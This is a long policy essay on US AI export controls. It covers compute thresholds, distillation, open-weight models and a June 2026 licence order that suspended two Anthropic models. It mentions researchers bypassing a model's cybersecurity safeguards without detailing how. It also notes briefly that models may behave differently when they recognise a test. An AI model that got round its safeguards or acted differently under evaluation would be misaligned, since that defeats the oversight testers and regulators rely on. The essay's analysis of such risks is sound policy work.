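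The guidance also stretches the military-intelligence clause, which applies when the exported item is intended for military intelligence. The exported item here is a chip. If a cloud provider trains a model in Malaysia and a Chinese intelligence unit later runs it in Beijing, the unit never uses the chips that trained it. BIS treated the model's purpose as the purpose of those chips. This makes sense as policy, since the chips produce the model, but BIS did not amend the clause to cover models. The BIS press release also described the guidance as covering both training and inference (running a finished model), but the policy statement covers only training.

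A developer subject to ECCN 4E091 could find out whether it needed a licence by counting the operations used to train its model, and a model that answered customers' questions for a Brazilian bank could require one. With that entry unenforced, the licence requirement under the May 2025 guidance depends on the model's use, whatever its training compute. A small model for missile design can trigger the requirement, while a much larger one for writing advertisements does not. The cloud provider or chip seller has to judge what the customer will do with the model, which is harder than calculating its training compute.

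To help with that judgement, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 red flags, seven due diligence measures and a longer set of recommended assurances. The table groups the red flags with the most relevant checks.

| Subject | Red flags | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase history | No advanced chips before October 2022, or a significant increase since then | Date of incorporation |
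| Ownership | Headquarters or ultimate parent unknown or undisclosed | Ownership structure |
| Location | A home address for a large order; an unknown installation site; an address shared with a restricted party; an office address that is not the company's own; a purchaser in a country that needs a licence | Certificate naming the end user and all other parties |
| Line of business | Little presence online; a recipient, such as a freight forwarder, with no evident need for many chips | Comparison of the order with the customer's business |
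| Data centre | No confirmation of enough power, cooling or space | Written attestation, ideally with a site visit or independent audit |
| Cloud users | No confirmation that users are not headquartered in China | Attestation that the provider does not offer the chips for training on behalf of companies from Macau or D:5 countries |

The red flags on purchase history apply to almost every growing AI company, so they give a seller little help in finding dishonest customers. A new company bought no advanced chips before October 2022, and an older one has probably bought many more since. The questions about ownership and installation sites are more useful because a legitimate customer can usually answer them.

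BIS also recommended that sellers give extra scrutiny to data centres that can run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts for itself, its server and cooling, 10 megawatts supports roughly 7,000 of them. At 40% of their full 16-bit speed, these chips would take nearly 14 months to reach the old threshold of 10^26 training operations. The recommendation therefore covered some sites too small to train a model above that threshold in a reasonable time. Exceeding 10 megawatts is only a reason to ask questions, and does not by itself mean that a site needs a licence.

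### A Malaysian data centre

Suppose a Malaysian-owned data centre lawfully imported 4,000 H100s from the United States. It rents them for three months to a start-up in Kuala Lumpur whose parent company is headquartered in Hangzhou. The start-up trains a general-purpose language model on them, using about 1.2 × 10^25 operations at the same 40% efficiency.

The start-up would need a licence to buy the chips, even in Malaysia, because its ultimate parent is Chinese. It can rent them more easily, because the data centre keeps the hardware. Renting may not even count as a transfer. BIS could argue that it does, because the chips have a new end use, but the policy statement refers to training "by the transferee", which better fits a company that takes possession of the chips.

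If BIS treats the rental as a transfer, the data centre must know who the training is for. Asking about ownership would probably settle this, since a subsidiary that trains a model for its parent is working on behalf of a Chinese company. If the start-up only had a Chinese investor and kept the model for its own business in Malaysia, the answer would be less clear.

The data centre must also know that the model will serve one of the forbidden uses. Any capable language model could help an intelligence officer summarise reports, but that possibility is well short of a high probability. A contract to supply the model to the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department would be enough. A request to train the model on missile design data would also be enough if the start-up's engineers explained that a Chinese missile programme would use the model. If the data centre learned only that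 Chinese army logistics staff would use the model, it would not have the knowledge the guidance describes, because BIS did not invoke the broader military clause there.

If the data centre has no such evidence, it can rent out the chips without a licence. If a red flag leads it to ask what the model is for and the start-up credibly describes a shopping assistant, the data centre can go ahead. If the parent gives the finished model to military intelligence a year later, the data centre has not broken the rule, because it did not know this would happen when it rented out the chips. An American engineer who works there needs a licence under § 744.6 only if the engineer knows of the forbidden purpose.

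The data centre may still turn the start-up away. Its chip supplier may have asked it to attest that it does not let companies headquartered in China train models on the chips. BIS recommended this assurance without limiting it to weapons or military intelligence, so a data centre that signs it gives up customers it could lawfully serve. BIS also warned that it may put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that "could support" the forbidden uses, even if they have broken no rule. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) observes that companies could therefore be listed without having the knowledge required for a violation. A listing could be worse than a fine for a business that depends on American chips, so such a business has reason to avoid Chinese customers whose plans it cannot check.

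ECCN 4E091 would not have covered the start-up's model, which was trained with about an eighth of the threshold compute. If the start-up had trained a shopping assistant with ten times as much compute, it would have needed a US licence under the January rule to send the weights to Hangzhou, and its application would have faced a presumption of denial. Under the May 2025 guidance, the data centre could have trained the larger shopping assistant without a licence, but it might have needed one to train the smaller model if it knew the model was meant for Chinese military intelligence.

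## Whether training compute still identified the most capable models

BIS chose the threshold in ECCN 4E091 before any model had reached 10^26 training operations. Some of the strongest models released in the nearly two years to December 2026 exceeded the threshold, but Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, did not.

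### Models above the threshold

The research institute Epoch AI maintains the main public database of training compute. Its first model above 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had 33 models at or above 10^25, but only one besides Grok 3 with an estimate above 10^26, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI later named Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run. In October 2026 the New York Times put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Public estimates place at least four models, from three developers, above the 10^26 threshold.

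Forecasters had expected more models trained with over 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above that threshold by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with 2027 estimates ranging from about 10 in its conservative scenario to about 80 in its aggressive one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 45 to 148 models above the threshold by the end of 2028. It estimated how much computing power would be available and divided it among models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

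Four is well below 30, but this does not prove the forecasts wrong, because many developers keep the necessary figures secret. Epoch AI had no estimate for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It calculates a model's compute when the developer discloses either the model's size and training data or its chips and training time. For some other models, it estimates compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its most speculative figures can be wrong by a factor of 31 in either direction, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. Epoch AI estimated that training Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, so the model may not have reached the threshold.

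Estimates made from benchmark scores also cannot show whether compute predicts capability, because they assume that it does. Anthropic published better evidence on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article by its chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), the article put most of Anthropic's frontier models at no more than 10^26 operations, and many at considerably less. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure included training after pre-training. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that McCandlish was describing most of the Claude models released in 2026. Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

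ECCN 4E091 would not have covered a model below the threshold of 10^26 training operations unless the rule on synthetic data raised its total. Nesov guesses that one of these models, Claude Opus 4.8, learned partly from Mythos 5. If Opus 4.8 was trained on enough data from Mythos, the operations used to train Mythos would also have counted toward its total, which could then have exceeded the threshold. Outsiders could not have checked this, because only Anthropic knows how it trained the model.

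Models released in 2025 had already weakened the link between compute and capability. GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Grok 4 used more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. One reason was a shortage of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that a run of 10^27 operations would occupy at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips for months, and did not expect one until 2027.

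If the New York Times estimate is right, OpenAI came close to that scale a year early. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Larger training runs therefore still matter for the most capable models, but compute is a poor way to rank models released within about a year of each other.

### The compute needed for a given capability

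The argument about efficiency began with the Chinese company DeepSeek. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3% of the compute set as the American threshold and less than a tenth of what Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B, which V3 beat on most of the tests DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. That figure excluded earlier research and failed experiments. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and a week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day.

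Many commentators concluded that China could do without large numbers of advanced chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the cost of a given capability was already falling about fourfold a year and that DeepSeek's V3 roughly fitted this trend. He argued that American companies would stay ahead because they could use the same methods with far more chips. This is a good defence of chip controls but not of a fixed compute threshold for weights, since training a model with a given dangerous ability would take less compute each year.

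*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted statistical models to more than 200 results on standard text-prediction tests from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that rate continued after BIS released its rule in January 2025, a developer in December 2026 could have used about 1.4 × 10^25 operations to match a model trained with 10^26 operations when the rule was released.

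Progress may since have become faster. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss (log-perplexity) of 13 models, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any later training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Better training methods could explain this, but so could much larger training runs. Because OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, the result might also partly reflect more programming data in training.

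### Reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use

Developers use reinforcement learning after pretraining to improve a model's reasoning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. On Epoch AI's index, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models that don't reason at length have gained 6 points a year. At the slower rate, a 22-point gain would take more than three and a half years, but o3 came out 11 months after GPT-4o.

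ECCN 4E091 counted the operations used in training after pre-training, but those operations can add far more capability than the same number used in pre-training. DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into R1 cost about $294,000, or roughly 5% of the cost of training V3. R1 solved 80% of the problems on AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 39% for V3, yet the two models' operation counts would differ little.

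No training threshold counts the computation a finished model uses to answer a question. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it generates, so a model with 50 billion active parameters uses about 5 × 10^13 operations for a 500-token answer. If the user has the model make 200 attempts of 50,000 tokens each and keeps the best, the total rises to about 10^18, or 20,000 times as much, while the model's training compute stays the same.

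In a controlled test at Epoch AI, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. It worked out the flaws from security patches that had not yet reached users. Such attacks are likely to get cheaper, since Epoch AI estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of performance drops by a factor of 9 to 900 each year.

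A developer that offers a model only through an API can limit how much computation each customer uses, but a customer with the weights can use as much as it likes. Computation at the time of use is therefore a reason to protect weights, even though it makes training compute a worse test of which weights to protect.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many thousands of questions, saves the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar text. The strong model's weights never leave its owner's computers, so the January 2025 rule would not have required a licence for answering the questions.

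When DeepSeek released R1, it also trained Qwen-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples produced mostly with R1. The trained model solved 73% of the AIME problems, compared with 47% when DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen-32B, without R1's examples. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, each pass through them took about 8 × 10^20 operations, less than a thousandth of 1% of the American threshold. The smaller model thus gained an ability that had taken far more computation to create in R1.

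BIS's rule on synthetic data could have brought some distilled models under the entry, including closed Chinese models trained on American-designed chips. But BIS would have had little chance of enforcing this inside China, and a company there could have avoided the entry by publishing the weights, as Chinese developers often do.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict using it to build competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November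 2026).

The people Reuters spoke to disagreed about how much distillation had helped Chinese models catch up. A US official said Washington regarded it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. DeepSeek's experiment shows that distillation can add a lot to a small model's reasoning, but it does not measure how much the leading Chinese models gained from American ones. V3's low training cost also owed much to its mixture-of-experts design and to DeepSeek's engineering. Chinese models' persistent lag of a few months doesn't settle the question either, because a developer that depended on copying would lag like this, and so would one with good engineers and fewer chips.

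Even if the US official is right, a licence requirement for weights would not stop distillation. To stop it, the American developer would have to detect and block accounts that collect its model's answers on a large scale, or the government would have to restrict remote access.

### Open-weight models and the rising threshold

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index he used with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when DeepSeek released it, so the gap has been a matter of months for almost two years.

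Other measures give similar or somewhat longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at about four months, both on Epoch AI's index and by the length of task that models can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put it at six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills. All these figures depend on the choice of tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark is a product of its era, so no single set of tests compares old and new models fairly. The figures also leave out models that developers have built but not released.

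Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably set BIS's rising threshold today, provided its licence lets people redistribute the weights. The threshold would be the number of operations needed to match the model with published methods, if that number is more than 10^26. The compute Moonshot used to train the model would be a natural starting point for estimating that number, but no reliable public figure exists.

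Amazon Ergo, which Raschka lists as having 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active, is a rough guide. If Amazon trained it on 40 trillion tokens, pre-training took about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Doubling that to allow for reinforcement learning gives 2.6 × 10^25. To reach 10^26 in pre-training alone, Amazon would have needed about 300 trillion tokens, nearly 20 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is at all similar, a developer could match it with fewer than 10^26 operations, and the threshold would not have risen.

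Nesov's guesses imply a higher threshold. He suggests that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that methods developed since have cut the requirement to about a third. Officials would have had to ignore those methods if they remain secret. Kimi K3.1 Pro now matches a later version of Fable, so on these guesses the threshold would be at least 3 × 10^26. The lower estimate is more plausible if distillation counts as a published training method.

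The table shows how both possible thresholds apply to the models with public compute figures, assuming their weights remain private. It does not account for the rule on synthetic data.

| Model | Training operations | Threshold of 10^26 | Threshold of 3 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Nearly 10^27 | Covered | Covered |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered |
| Claude Opus 4 | About 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Probably covered | Exempt |
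| Most Claude models released in 2026 | No more than 10^26 | Exempt | Exempt |

Raising the threshold would have changed little for the Claude models of 2026, because most of them were already below the original threshold. It would also have left licence requirements on some models that BIS had no reason to control. Grok 4, for example, dates from July 2025, and anyone can now download a much better model. Exporting Grok 4 would still require a licence under either threshold, because xAI used so many operations to train it.

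Another problem is that the rule relies on an average of benchmarks. The longer gap in cyber skills suggests that a closed model could match the best open one overall and still be months ahead at hacking. Once the threshold had risen above that model's training compute, its developer could have sent the weights to almost any customer, unless an end-use or end-user clause applied.

### Thresholds in other laws

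Two other jurisdictions have compute thresholds in force. Neither requires a licence to export weights.

| Law | Trigger | Main consequence | Other ways to adjust coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity duties | The Commission can designate models below the threshold, and developers can contest the presumption of risk |
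| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Publication of safety information and incident reporting | Additional duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |

The EU's lower threshold probably covers many of the Claude models that ECCN 4E091 would have missed. It also covers many older ones, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed it by the end of 2028. The European Commission can correct for models the threshold wrongly covers or misses using other evidence, such as a model's abilities and number of users.

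California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, as BIS did. A Claude model below that threshold is not a "frontier model" under the state's law, but some of the law's duties apply to the company. Because Anthropic's revenue exceeds $500 million, it must publish its approach to catastrophic risks if it has trained any model above the threshold. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a bill that explicitly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million.

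The 10^26 threshold is also becoming cheaper to reach. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. If chip rental prices fell at the same rate, the training run that Clark priced at $104 million in 2024 would cost about $47 million in 2026.

### Alternative triggers

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies instead of individual models, with a trigger such as $1 billion a year of spending on AI research and development. Accountants can verify such a figure, and a company cannot avoid the trigger by training a better model with less compute. This approach suits rules on a developer's internal security and testing better than it suits export licensing, because a large company also makes harmless translation models, and its size does not show which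 model weights are dangerous. DeepSeek could also have been below a spending threshold when it trained R1.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers compare their models by pretraining loss. He wanted them to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Unlike an operation count, pretraining loss reflects improvements in training methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter who considered it better than compute alone for that reason.

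Pretraining loss still does not account for reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that Anthropic is concerned a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Developers could also use the delay to find better training methods.

Developers would also need a common unit, because they divide text into tokens differently (Davidmanheim 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one developer divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, the models' losses per token are 0.77 and 0.56. Pachocki expects important new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, so the first model would seem to be approaching that range and the second to have passed it. Measuring loss per character would solve this, but a regulator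 would still need a shared test text that no developer had trained on.

Capability tests address the danger more directly than training compute does. If a model builds a working attack on Firefox in a controlled test, officials know it can do so. A failed test is much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, because another team might succeed with better instructions, more attempts or additional software, and a customer who receives the weights can retrain the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase and warns that developers may not yet be testing for the abilities future models will have.

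Tests are also awkward legal triggers because a model's result can change when someone finds a better way to use it. BIS could partly solve this by naming an approved laboratory and accepting its result for a fixed period. The laboratory would still need access to secret models and enough staff to test them quickly. Officials would also have to decide which abilities justify a control.

Heim and Koessler's case for using compute only as a first filter holds up against some of these objections. Including a harmless model is a small mistake for a filter, but missing a dangerous one is more serious, and a filter at 10^26 would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. A filter at 10^25 would probably catch most leading closed models for now. It would have missed DeepSeek-R1, but an export control on closed weights would not have covered that model.

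The lower threshold would be reasonable for reporting and testing. A worldwide licence requirement at 10^25 would have covered dozens of models in 2025, including many that newer open-weight models have since surpassed.

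## The June 2026 licence order for two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to cut off access to an AI model for the first time. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person. The department relied on the military-intelligence clause, § 744.22, and on the power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It did not use the list entry, ECCN 4E091, which was still in the regulations but unenforced. The department withdrew the requirement after 18 days.

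### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had warned about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model and held it back from wide release. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, says the company released Fable 5, a public version with added cybersecurity safeguards, on 9 June. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist.

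A week before Anthropic released Fable, the president issued an executive order on frontier AI. Under its voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, S&P Global (2026) reports. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing" of AI models, the law firm Spencer Fane notes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Federal agencies had until August to set up the testing process, so it did not yet exist when Fable was released.

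Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, an is-informed letter to Anthropic. It required an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models, according to News Times (2026), which reprinted Bloomberg's report. The requirement applied to every destination and to every "foreign person". Anthropic therefore needed a licence to let a Canadian engineer on a work visa use the models in San Francisco or to provide them to a bank in Frankfurt.

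The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available. Lutnick seems to have intended this result. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes a Wall Street Journal account of a call that evening between Lutnick and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Lutnick answered "That's the point" when Amodei said the letter meant the company could not have the model out.

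### The administration's account and the company's

The order came after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported that they had found a way round Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was and what happened next.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's version of events, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents alongside Anthropic's. Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. By his account, the weakness could help make a cyber weapon work, and the government turned to export controls only as a last resort. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that, according to an unnamed official, the administration had first tried to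 get Anthropic to pause the release. Another official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026, Fox Business).

BIS's head, Kessler, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. A member asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, and Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the decision. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department.

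Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company had examined what it believed to be the underlying report and found a few minor software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Before the release, it had spent weeks testing the safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make safeguards impossible to bypass, so the same standard would stop almost every new frontier model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law.

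The public evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious the weakness was. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter backing its position. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had read the Amazon report, said it should never have led to an export control. The administration's more alarming assessment is based on officials' statements. Officials have given consistent accounts of whether they offered the company a chance to act first, and Anthropic did not address the point in its 12 June statement. thezvi considers the finding trivial but still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down when the White House asked, and argued its case afterwards.

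### How the department eased and lifted the order

On 26 June, after almost daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

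Fable 5 stayed under the full licence requirement, although it was the version with safeguards for public use. Officials could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public, which may explain why the more dangerous model came back first. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on the same day. OpenAI was responding to a government request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but objected to "the idea of the government picking the customers".

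Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. He said publicly that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reports.

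According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic announced that it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also promised the government access to frontier models before release, rapid warnings about new ways to bypass its safeguards, and computing power for joint research. It began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies on a common scale for rating how serious such bypasses are.

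Anthropic's commitments on future models covered much more than the weakness that had prompted the order. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so, and gave the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

Even without a licence requirement, Anthropic did not immediately offer Mythos 5 to everyone who could lawfully receive it. According to MLex (2026), the company said it had clearance to release the model to US organisations and would coordinate with the government on adding other domestic and international partners. Foreign partners were therefore still waiting for a decision in which US officials had a say.

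### A clause about ten countries

Section 744.22 covers military intelligence in ten countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick's letter covered the whole world, which Mayer Brown calls "without precedent". The letter therefore applied to the bank in Frankfurt, even though the bank is not an intelligence service and Germany is not one of the ten countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that the letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

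The department's best argument is that the clause mentions diversion as well as use. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a German company or buy someone else's login, and Anthropic could not reliably tell who its users were. BIS had used similar reasoning in January 2025, when it required a licence to send controlled weights to any country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for finding a risk.

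But spies could obtain almost any useful online product through a third country. If that possibility justified a worldwide requirement, the clause's list of countries would limit nothing. The letter also did not restrict American users, although an American can sell a login as easily as a German can. BIS reviews licence applications under § 744.22 with a presumption of denial, which makes sense for supplying Russian military intelligence but not for supplying a Canadian hospital. A letter limited to the ten countries, and to customers whose identity Anthropic could not verify, would have been much closer to the clause's text.

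### The power over emerging technologies

The letter's other legal ground, section 4817(b)(1), is not limited to particular users or countries, so it fits a worldwide requirement better. It allows interim controls, such as informing a person that a licence is required, on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

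The difficulty is procedural, because the power applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had followed the required interagency and public notice steps (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler told Congress a month later that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary, because BIS does not need the State, Defense and Energy departments to approve an is-informed letter. That may be enough for § 744.22, but it does not show that anyone had identified the two models under section 4817. The department could point out that it listed AI as a category in 2018, but it did so only in a request for comments.

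It is also unclear what "technology" the department was controlling. The 2018 Act defines the term as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown notes that the letter named no such item, and that the department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless makes the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern.

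This argument is strong when applied to a copy of the weights. Rozenshtein calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export law and thinks a control on them would have applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The order's effect on ordinary customers depended on whether using a model remotely is an export, because they never receive the weights.

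### Whether remote access is an export

BIS had issued three advisory opinions on services comparable to remote use of a model, and they were still on its website in June 2026.

In the first, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. Sending controlled software or a technical manual to a customer, however, would be an export. Section 744.6, on US persons' support for weapons programmes, still applied to the service.

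Under the 2011 opinion, a cloud company could employ a foreign national to monitor and maintain its servers without making a deemed export of the customer files stored there, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute. The employee's access to other controlled technology could still require a licence.

The third opinion covers the situation most like using a chatbot. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concerned customers who use a program on the provider's server without downloading it. BIS found that the software was not exported, even when the program was a controlled encryption product and the user was a foreign government. It added that "there may be export of technology in this context", which leaves room for controlling what a program sends back.

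The letter relied on the assumption that giving a foreigner access to a model could count as a "release" of it, the term the EAR uses for deemed exports. Harvard Law Review expects the department to defend this by citing the risk of distillation. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers distil its models. The essay replies that BIS said in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. It adds that BIS does not treat sharing an ordinary program's object code (the version a computer runs) with a foreign national in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation also takes many thousands of answers, but the letter required a licence for any access.

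The department could also argue that individual answers are technology. If Fable explained how to build a hacking tool that the EAR controls, the explanation might be information necessary to develop the tool, and Anthropic would have sent it to the customer. This argument fits the qualification in the 2014 opinion and is the department's most plausible basis for controlling a model's output. But it would cover only the dangerous answers. Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, so a foreign student who wanted help with an essay also lost access. Rozenshtein concludes that a complete ban would need a preventive justification: that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers.

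The opinions are limited as precedents because BIS based each one on the facts a particular company had described. In 2009, the customers were running their own programs on rented machines, whereas a frontier model supplies the skill as well as the computing power. That difference is a good reason for Congress or BIS to write a new rule, but the older reasoning still applies to the rules as they stood in June. BIS looked for an item that moved from the provider to the user, and a customer who asks a question does not receive the model.

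### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives had already passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). The bill would let BIS regulate remote access alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers, issue licences for it and punish violations. The House version, as reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Remote Access Security Act*, defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item under US jurisdiction "through a network connection, including the internet or a cloud computing service", from somewhere other than where the item is. A question sent from Toronto to a model in Virginia would probably count as remote access under this definition.

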